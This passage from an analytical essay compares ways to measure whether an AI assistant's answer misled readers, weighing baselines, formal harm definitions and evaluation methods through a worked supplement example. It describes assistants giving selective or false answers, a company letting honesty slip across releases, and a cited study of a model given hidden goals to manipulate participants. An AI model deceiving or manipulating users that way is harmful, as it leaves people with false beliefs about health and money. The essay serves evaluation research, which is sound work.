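If the default level is 0.30, the answer didn't harm her, because 0.35 is above it. If the default is 0.40, the level she started from, the answer harmed her, even if the assistant could only have given this answer or refused, as the company might insist. A refusal would have sent her to the seller's page and left her at 0.30, but the definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use allows us to hold some facts as they actually were while we change the act. She never actually read the seller's page, and if we hold that fact fixed, a refusal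 leaves her at 0.40. The answer therefore caused a worse outcome and harmed her, though it didn't strictly harm her, because a refusal would really have left her at 0.30. If the honest answer was also an option, the answer she got strictly harmed her.

Richens and colleagues can also hold facts fixed, using a more general version of their formula that ignores some causal routes. Beckers and colleagues object that this version leaves the choice of routes too open.

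| What the user must supply | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A standard | An answer to compare with | A level of accuracy to compare with |
| Options | The actual answer and the default | Every answer the assistant could have given |
| Value of beliefs | A utility for each belief | A utility for each belief, from 0 to 1 |
| Causal model | How this reader would have responded to the default | How her belief depends on the answer and other sources |

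Unlike Richens and colleagues, Beckers and colleagues can use the reader's prior belief as the standard, because a default level needn't result from any action. The two accounts also differ on accidents, such as when a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. For Richens and colleagues, the harm is zero if following the guidelines is the default action, because the doctor did exactly that. Beckers and colleagues find it obvious that the doctor harmed the patient without doing anything wrong.

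The honest report of an unlucky trial is a similar accident. It raises a reader's credence in a false claim from 0.5 to 0.9, so her utility falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the default action is honest reporting, the report does not harm her. If the default is a level of 0.5, it does, because silence would have left her at that level. Someone judging whether the assistant behaved properly will prefer the default action, while someone recording what happened to the reader will prefer the default level.

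Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the level. They imagine a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do, but misses an operable tumour in one patient, who dies. The family compares his death with what would have happened if a human doctor had read the scan and, as is probable, found the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system was the best policy, and that the comparison should stay within that policy. On this account, the family and the hospital disagree about the default, and Beckers and colleagues see it as a strength of the definition that it exposes the disagreement without settling it.

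### What this costs the harm principle

John Stuart Mill held that the state may interfere with people's conduct only to prevent harm to others. Petersen favours the counterfactual baseline but argues that it creates a problem for this *harm principle*. For example, someone wonders whether to give 5% or 6% of her salary to charity, and gives 5%. On this baseline, she harmed nobody if she would otherwise have given 4%, but she harmed the people who missed out if she would otherwise have given 6%. Hardly anyone thinks the state has a reason to stop her, even in the second case.

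Supporters of the principle usually respond that only *wrongful* harm counts. Petersen objects that they then need a moral theory to decide what is wrongful, and that they could use that theory to decide what to criminalise without a harm principle. The underlying difficulty, which McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi call a "scope problem" in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*, is that the definition of harm has to be narrow enough to protect liberty without leaving out real harms.

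A rule that regulators may act only against answers that mislead people would face the same dilemma. Under the honest-answer baseline, an answer that leaves 16% of readers mistaken when 15% was possible has misled someone. If the rule instead covers only answers that fall short of what the assistant owed its readers, then its scope depends on a theory of what assistants owe their readers, and "misled" seems redundant.

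The redundancy isn't complete, however. A theory of duty can establish that the assistant should have mentioned the heart-attack trials, but not whether leaving them out changed the beliefs of half the readers or none. A regulator deciding which of a thousand omissions to pursue would want to know how many readers each one affected.

### Which alternative the conversation is about

Another response to the golf clubs example is to deny that there is a single right baseline. The philosopher Alastair Norcross takes this view, which *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston 2025) sets out and criticises. "If she had not done it" might mean that she stays still, that she isn't there at all, or that she does whatever she would most likely have done instead. Norcross finds counterexamples to each reading.

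One of them closely resembles the supplement case. A victim will suffer agony unless someone presses one of a hundred buttons. Button 99 reduces the agony very slightly, each lower number reduces it further, and button 0 prevents it altogether. A passer-by who could press any of them presses 99. She has helped compared with doing nothing, but Norcross thinks she has clearly harmed the victim, since she could have pressed 0. Similarly, the assistant's answer left 65% of readers mistaken, when silence would have left 70% mistaken and its best answer 15%. Eggleston disputes Norcross's verdict and defends the ordinary counterfactual account.

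Norcross himself proposes that an act harms someone if it leaves her worse off than the *appropriate alternative* would have, and that the conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate. Suppose a father's will leaves his son half the estate. Without a will the son would have inherited everything, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. It can be true that the will harmed him when people are discussing his plans for the whole estate, and that it benefited him when they are discussing how he treated his father.

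Eggleston points out the odd consequence that someone could correctly call an act harmful on Monday and then, with no new facts, correctly say on Tuesday that her Monday statement was true and that the act wasn't harmful. Northcott, who also makes harm relative to the contrast a question presupposes, would explain the oddity as a breach of conversational rules, because Tuesday's listeners have a different contrast in mind. Carlson doubts that a contrastive version does much to rescue the counterfactual account.

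Contextualism seems to describe correctly how people argue about AI answers. The company talks about the dreadful search results, the critic talks about the missing trials, and each can be telling the truth in their own conversation. But contextualism makes the verdict depend partly on what people pay attention to, which a company with a large publicity budget can influence. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* ties the relevant alternatives to the situation, which on this view raises certain questions about what is good for the person affected. Only some of the acts open to the agent bear directly on those questions. A reader who asks whether a supplement prevents heart attacks has raised such a question, and a press release about the quality of search results doesn't change that question.

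### Misled but better off

So far, having an accurate belief has counted as being well off, but a person can have one without the other. Petersen mentions Paul, who is on his way to the airport when a reckless driver breaks his leg. Paul misses his flight, the plane crashes, and overall he is better off for the broken leg.

The driver in this example could instead be an assistant. Paul asks when his flight leaves, and the assistant gives him a time two hours too late. He already had the right time in mind, he would have found it on the airline's website, and any honest answer would have included it, so the assistant misled him by all four baselines. It also saved his life, because if it had told him the truth, he would have had an accurate belief about the departure time, caught the flight and died.

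Both formal accounts can express this because they leave the utility function to the user. The wrong time harmed Paul if utility is the accuracy of his belief, but benefited him if utility is how his life goes. The answer also depends on the period considered. Northcott discusses a television character whose legs are shattered in an accident and who then receives bionic ones that let him run faster than ever. The accident was bad for him that week but good for him in the long run, and we can legitimately ask about either period. Similarly, if we consider only the hour after Paul read the wrong time, it harmed him by making him miss his flight.

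Some philosophers would add that Paul was harmed in one respect even though he gained overall, like a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring the winning goal. That is plausible if knowing the truth is part of a good life, but less so if beliefs matter only for what they lead us to do. We don't have to settle this if we use Sobel's distinction between deception and damage, because we then score the belief and the decision separately. Paul's luck also doesn't make it acceptable to give people false departure times. Petersen notes that the law deals with *types* of act, and reckless driving is a crime because it usually harms people or puts them at risk, regardless of how it affected Paul.

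## When the baseline changes the verdict, and how to choose one

Some answers mislead readers by any baseline, and others only by some. Suppose the same readers could put their question to four assistants. The first gives the selective answer about cholesterol, and 65% of readers end up believing that the supplement prevents heart attacks. The second refuses to answer, and 70% believe it, the same share as with no answer at all. (This assumes that readers don't take the refusal as a hint.) The third gives a cautious honest answer, which mentions the heart-attack trials but hedges so much that 30% still believe the claim. The fourth says outright that the supplement prevents heart attacks, and 90% believe it.

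| Answer | Believe the claim | Prior baseline (60%) | No-answer baseline (70%) | Reference-answer baseline (45%) | Honest-answer baseline (15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious honest answer | 30% | −30 | −40 | −15 | +15 |
| Selective truth | 65% | +5 | −5 | +20 | +50 |
| Refusal | 70% | +10 | 0 | +25 | +55 |
| Plain falsehood | 90% | +30 | +20 | +45 | +75 |

The falsehood is worse than all four baselines, so its critics don't need to agree on which baseline to use. The cautious answer is worse than only one baseline, the best honest answer. The verdicts on the selective answer and the refusal depend on the baseline.

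An answer misleads by every baseline if it leaves more believers than the highest of the four figures, which here is 70%. The selective answer leaves 65%, which is too few here but would be enough in the country with the good health page. Only 40% of readers there would believe the claim after their own search, so the highest figure is the 60% who believed it beforehand. A plain falsehood can also fail to exceed the highest figure, as in the preemption case, if the sellers' pages would have convinced just as many readers.

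### What stays the same

Every baseline in the table ranks the four answers in the same order, with the same gaps between them. The selective answer is always 5 points better than the refusal and 35 points worse than the cautious answer. As with a fixed reference answer, we subtract the same number from every answer in a column. If two answers leave belief errors *A* and *B*, and the baseline figure is *b*, then:

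*(A − b) − (B − b) = A − B*

A developer who only has to choose among these four answers can therefore ignore the argument about baselines and pick the answer that leaves the fewest people mistaken.

But *b* has to be the same for both answers, and the honest-answer baseline may differ between assistants. The assistant that never found the heart-attack trials had a shortfall of 25 points (65 − 40). Suppose another assistant had the trials and gave an answer that leaves 55% of readers believing the claim. Its shortfall is 40 points (55 − 15) because it withheld more of what it knew, yet its readers are better informed than the first assistant's.

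The figure also changes from one question to the next. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, an investment or an invented nutritional supplement. Some then talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them one way, while the control group read flip cards that favoured one side. The researchers reported the odds that people who talked to the model strengthened or switched their view in the intended direction, relative to the odds in the control group.

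In the supplement task, one version of the model had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive anyone. People who talked to it were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read the cards. The conversations may still have had considerable influence, because the cards were also biased and worked unusually well in this task, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that stronger cards may partly explain why the model seemed less effective on health than on finance.

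To see how large this distortion can be, suppose a model switches 40% of people's views in both tasks, while the cards switch 20% in finance and 40% in health. The odds ratio is about 2.7 in finance and exactly 1 in health, so the model looks powerful in finance and harmless in health even though it is equally persuasive in both. Comparisons within a task are safer. The version of the model instructed to use manipulative tactics switched more people's views about supplements than the version told not to deceive. Both versions were compared with the same cards, so the choice of cards can't explain the difference.

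### Counting misleading answers

People who evaluate AI systems often want a total, such as the number of questions on which a model misled its readers. Suppose ten questions each have the same four baseline figures as the supplement question. Model M leaves 65% of readers with a false belief on every question. Model N gives a plainly false answer to four of them, which leaves 90% of readers with a false belief, and a cautious, honest answer to the other six, which leaves 30% with one.

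On average, M leaves 65% of readers with a false belief and N leaves 54%, so M is worse by 11 percentage points whichever baseline we subtract. The table shows two other ways of summarizing the results. One counts the questions on which readers did worse than the baseline. The other averages the differences from the baseline over the ten questions, counting every improvement as zero.

| Baseline | M: questions that misled | N: questions that misled | M: average with improvements set to zero | N: average with improvements set to zero |
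|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10 | 4 | 5 points | 12 points |
| No answer | 0 | 4 | 0 points | 8 points |
| Reference answer | 10 | 4 | 20 points | 18 points |
| Honest answer | 10 | 10 | 50 points | 39 points |

Compared with what readers believed before, M misleads on ten questions and N on four. Compared with no answer, M's count drops to zero and N's stays at four, even though M's results are the same in both rows. M's 65% happens to fall between the two baselines, 60% and 70%, so a small change in the baseline changes the verdict on all ten of its answers.

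Counting improvements as zero can reverse the ranking even when the baseline stays the same. Compared with prior belief, M misleads on more questions than N, but each of M's answers adds only 5 points, while each of N's four falsehoods adds 30.

The plain average won't suit everyone, because it lets N's six good answers offset its four falsehoods, and the people who asked those four questions may not have asked any of the others. The harm formula of Richens and colleagues sets improvements to zero for this reason. To apply it here, we can score each model by the share of readers who end up right, minus a weight times the harm. With no answer as the default, M scores 0.35 and N scores 0.46 − 0.08 × weight, so M is ahead when the weight is above about 1.4. With the reference answer as the default, N is ahead at every weight, because more of its readers end up right and it does less harm. Someone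 who gives harm a weight of 2 would therefore choose M with the first default and N with the second.

(These harms treat the readers of each question as one group. The harm to individual readers could be greater.)

### Falsehood produced and falsehood left uncorrected

We can write the shortfall as a sum:

*shortfall = effect + (belief error with no answer − belief error after the best honest answer)*

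For the selective answer, this is 50 = −5 + 55. Without the assistant, readers would have held 55 points of false belief that an honest answer would have removed. The selective answer reduced this by a net 5 points (the −5), leaving 50.

The 55 is the same for all four answers. The falsehood's shortfall is 20 + 55, because it added 20 points of false belief and failed to remove the 55 that could have been removed. The cautious answer's shortfall is −40 + 55, because it removed 40 of those 55 points.

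The split is most useful when the shortfall alone would hide a difference. In the country with the good health page, 40% of readers would believe the claim without an answer. If the best honest answer would still leave 15% believing it, the selective answer's shortfall is again 50 points, but here the answer produced 25 points of that false belief and failed to remove the other 25. Replacing the selective answer with the best honest one would reduce false belief by 50 points in both countries, but switching the assistant off would reduce it only in the country with the good health page.

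Many people also think it is worse to give someone a false belief than to leave one uncorrected, and they can weight the two differently. The effect is a net figure, so an effect of zero or less doesn't show that the answer gave nobody a false belief.

### Matching the baseline to the purpose

Doctors don't ask whether a drug is effective without having some alternative in mind, and Richens and colleagues think that questions about harm work the same way. They count the need to choose a default action as an advantage of their account, and illustrate the choice with several versions of a story in which a patient dies:

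- If we ask whether a treatment harmed him, we probably want to compare it with no treatment.
- If the guidelines required a doctor to treat him and she didn't, the comparison is with the treatment she should have given.
- If a passer-by with no duty of care didn't treat him, the comparison is with no treatment. That is what the passer-by actually did, so the harm is zero.

The doctor and the passer-by behaved identically, but they get different verdicts because we ask whether the doctor did her duty, and the passer-by had none. For the patient who has an allergic reaction, Richens and colleagues choose no treatment as the default, although the guideline treatment might seem more natural. They do so because the question is what the drug did to the patient, not whether the doctor behaved properly.

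To learn **what a deployment does to people's beliefs**, we should compare it with no answer, and the control group should do whatever people would do without the assistant. Recent studies show that a control group can easily differ from this. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), one group used ChatGPT without a search engine, and the control group could use Google with its AI features switched off. The researchers wanted to separate conventional search from chatting with an AI, and accepted that students normally have a different experience. This is a good control for studying how chatting compares with searching. It would be a poor one for a university considering a ban on ChatGPT, because its students would still see AI summaries on Google.

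*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, raises a similar difficulty. Search engines now include AI, and AI has written some of the pages they find, so a control group with ordinary internet access also gets some help from AI. According to the standard, this makes the control less "clean". That is a defect if the test is meant to measure what AI as a whole has changed, because the ideal control group would search a web without AI. But if the test is meant to inform a decision about releasing one more assistant, researchers should leave the AI in, because people who don't get the assistant will search the web as it is now.

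*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to specify and justify their control condition, and lists four options without ranking them: no tool, a placebo interface, another tool, or standard practice. It also provides a template for reporting results, with a space for the alternative that the AI was compared with. Using it in the supplement case, the company would report that the assistant's answer lowered false belief by 5 points among people who asked about the supplement, compared with their own web search. With that comparison stated, readers can see that the claim isn't about honesty. The guidelines are new, and their developers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies better.

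**To tell whether a phrase is at fault**, we need to compare the answer with a copy in which only that phrase is changed. The guidelines recommend something similar for whole systems. They suggest giving the control group an identical interface with the AI features disabled, so that a better interface can't explain the result. This is the right control for separating the effect of the AI from the effect of its interface, but it makes a poor no-answer baseline because nobody would use such an interface in ordinary life.

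For **a breach of a duty to inform**, we compare the response with the best honest answer, as in the case of the doctor who should have treated the patient. The baseline for a refusal therefore depends on whether the assistant had a duty to answer. If it had no duty, we compare the refusal with no answer and get zero, as with the passer-by. If it had one, we compare the refusal with the best honest answer and get +55. People may still disagree about whether the duty exists, but they can argue about that directly, and another survey of readers wouldn't help.

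The **prior baseline** is a substitute for when there is only before-and-after data, such as ratings from a single group of users. It works well if readers had nowhere else to look. The simulated listeners whose beliefs Abdulhai and colleagues scored with belief misalignment had only one speaker to learn from, so comparing with their prior beliefs makes sense. The supplement readers, however, would have searched without the answer, and their false belief would have drifted from 60% to 70%. Ignoring that 10-point drift reverses the sign of the selective answer's effect, but not the falsehood's, which left belief 30 points above the prior. A before-and-after change is therefore safest to interpret when it is larger than any drift that could plausibly have happened anyway.

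People also change their ratings for reasons unrelated to the answer. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) measured beliefs before and after an AI response. Participants switched sides to agree with the AI in 21.0% of cases and moved away from its position in 19.3%, sometimes when it had already agreed with them. Some may have misread or distrusted the response, and others may have just given a different rating the second time. The before-and-after figures don't show how much each of these contributed. A group that rated the same statements twice without seeing a response would show how much ratings change on their own.

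### When the baseline is another AI

For dangerous capabilities, developers often use another baseline, the AI that people already have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that many developers now judge a model by its *marginal risk*, the difference between its risk and that of a baseline, but that they choose different baselines. If the baseline keeps moving, total risk can rise without anyone noticing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) raises the same concern about comparing new models with earlier AI rather than with what people can do without AI.

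This could also happen with false beliefs. Suppose a company approves any new version of its assistant that raises the share of mistaken readers by at most 5 percentage points over the previous version. The original version gives the best honest answer and leaves 15% of readers mistaken. Each new version describes the supplement slightly more favorably and adds 5 points. After ten releases, all of which passed the test, 65% of readers are mistaken.

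*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can help judge what a particular release adds, but recommends against making that the only comparison. Using more than one baseline would work here too. Comparing an answer with the previous version's shows whether the company's latest change made things worse. Comparing it with the original honest answer, or with a fixed reference answer, would have revealed the 50-point decline.

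### Whether two numbers can give a verdict

People most often want to know whether an answer did more harm than silence and whether the assistant could have done better. The effect and the shortfall together cover both questions, so reporting both is a sensible default. An obvious objection is that two numbers don't produce a single verdict. The company and the critic can each keep quoting the number that suits them, and the regulator is no closer to a decision.

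But the effect and the shortfall conflict less than the objection implies. For a given question and assistant, they always differ by the same amount (55 points here), so using either one gives the same ranking of any two answers. They also bear on different decisions, the effect on whether readers should have the assistant at all and the shortfall on whether the company should rewrite the answer. In the supplement case, the company should keep the assistant running and correct its answer.

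The objection is stronger when someone needs a single yes or no, such as whether to allow a model's release. A regulator could combine the numbers in a rule, for example by approving an answer only if its effect is below zero and its shortfall is at most 20 points. The cautious honest answer passes, with an effect of −40 and a shortfall of 15, and the other three fail. Experiments can't show whether the limit should be 20 or 10, because that depends on how much avoidable error the regulator will accept.

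When researchers choose the baseline matters more than how many figures they report. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers name one primary outcome before the experiment begins, or a combination with weights they can justify, and tie it to the decision the study is meant to inform. If they change it later, they should report both versions. Applied to baselines, this would stop a company from looking at all four differences after the experiment and then choosing the no-answer baseline because it gives the most favorable result.

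*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that studies should aim to understand how AI changes what people do, instead of running a single test of whether it helped. In that laboratory, the AI sometimes badly confused volunteers by giving them false details about the equipment. A verdict of "helped" or "didn't help" wouldn't record this, although a developer would want to know it. The researchers also think the definition of "uplift" should follow from an explicit account of the risk in question, which is another way of matching the measure to its purpose.

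The simplest way to serve people who prefer different baselines is to publish the percentage and number of readers for each group, not just the differences between groups. If a report gives 65% after the answer, 70% after no answer and 15% after the best honest answer, people can calculate the difference from either baseline. Someone with a different purpose can also add a group later, provided its readers are comparable.

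The effect may be far harder to measure than the other figure, though. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 5-point gap between 65% and 70%, a study would need about 2,300 readers in each group if it uses the strict significance threshold of 0.005 that the guidelines recommend for new claims about AI. By the same calculation, detecting the 50-point gap between 65% and 15% would take about 20 readers per group. So a small study might establish that an assistant withheld something important without establishing whether readers would have been better off on their own.

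Researchers can show a shortfall by testing any honest answer the assistant could have given, even if it isn't the best one. If they test only the cautious answer, which leaves 30% of readers mistaken, they know that the selective answer fell short by at least 35 points. A better honest answer could only increase that figure.
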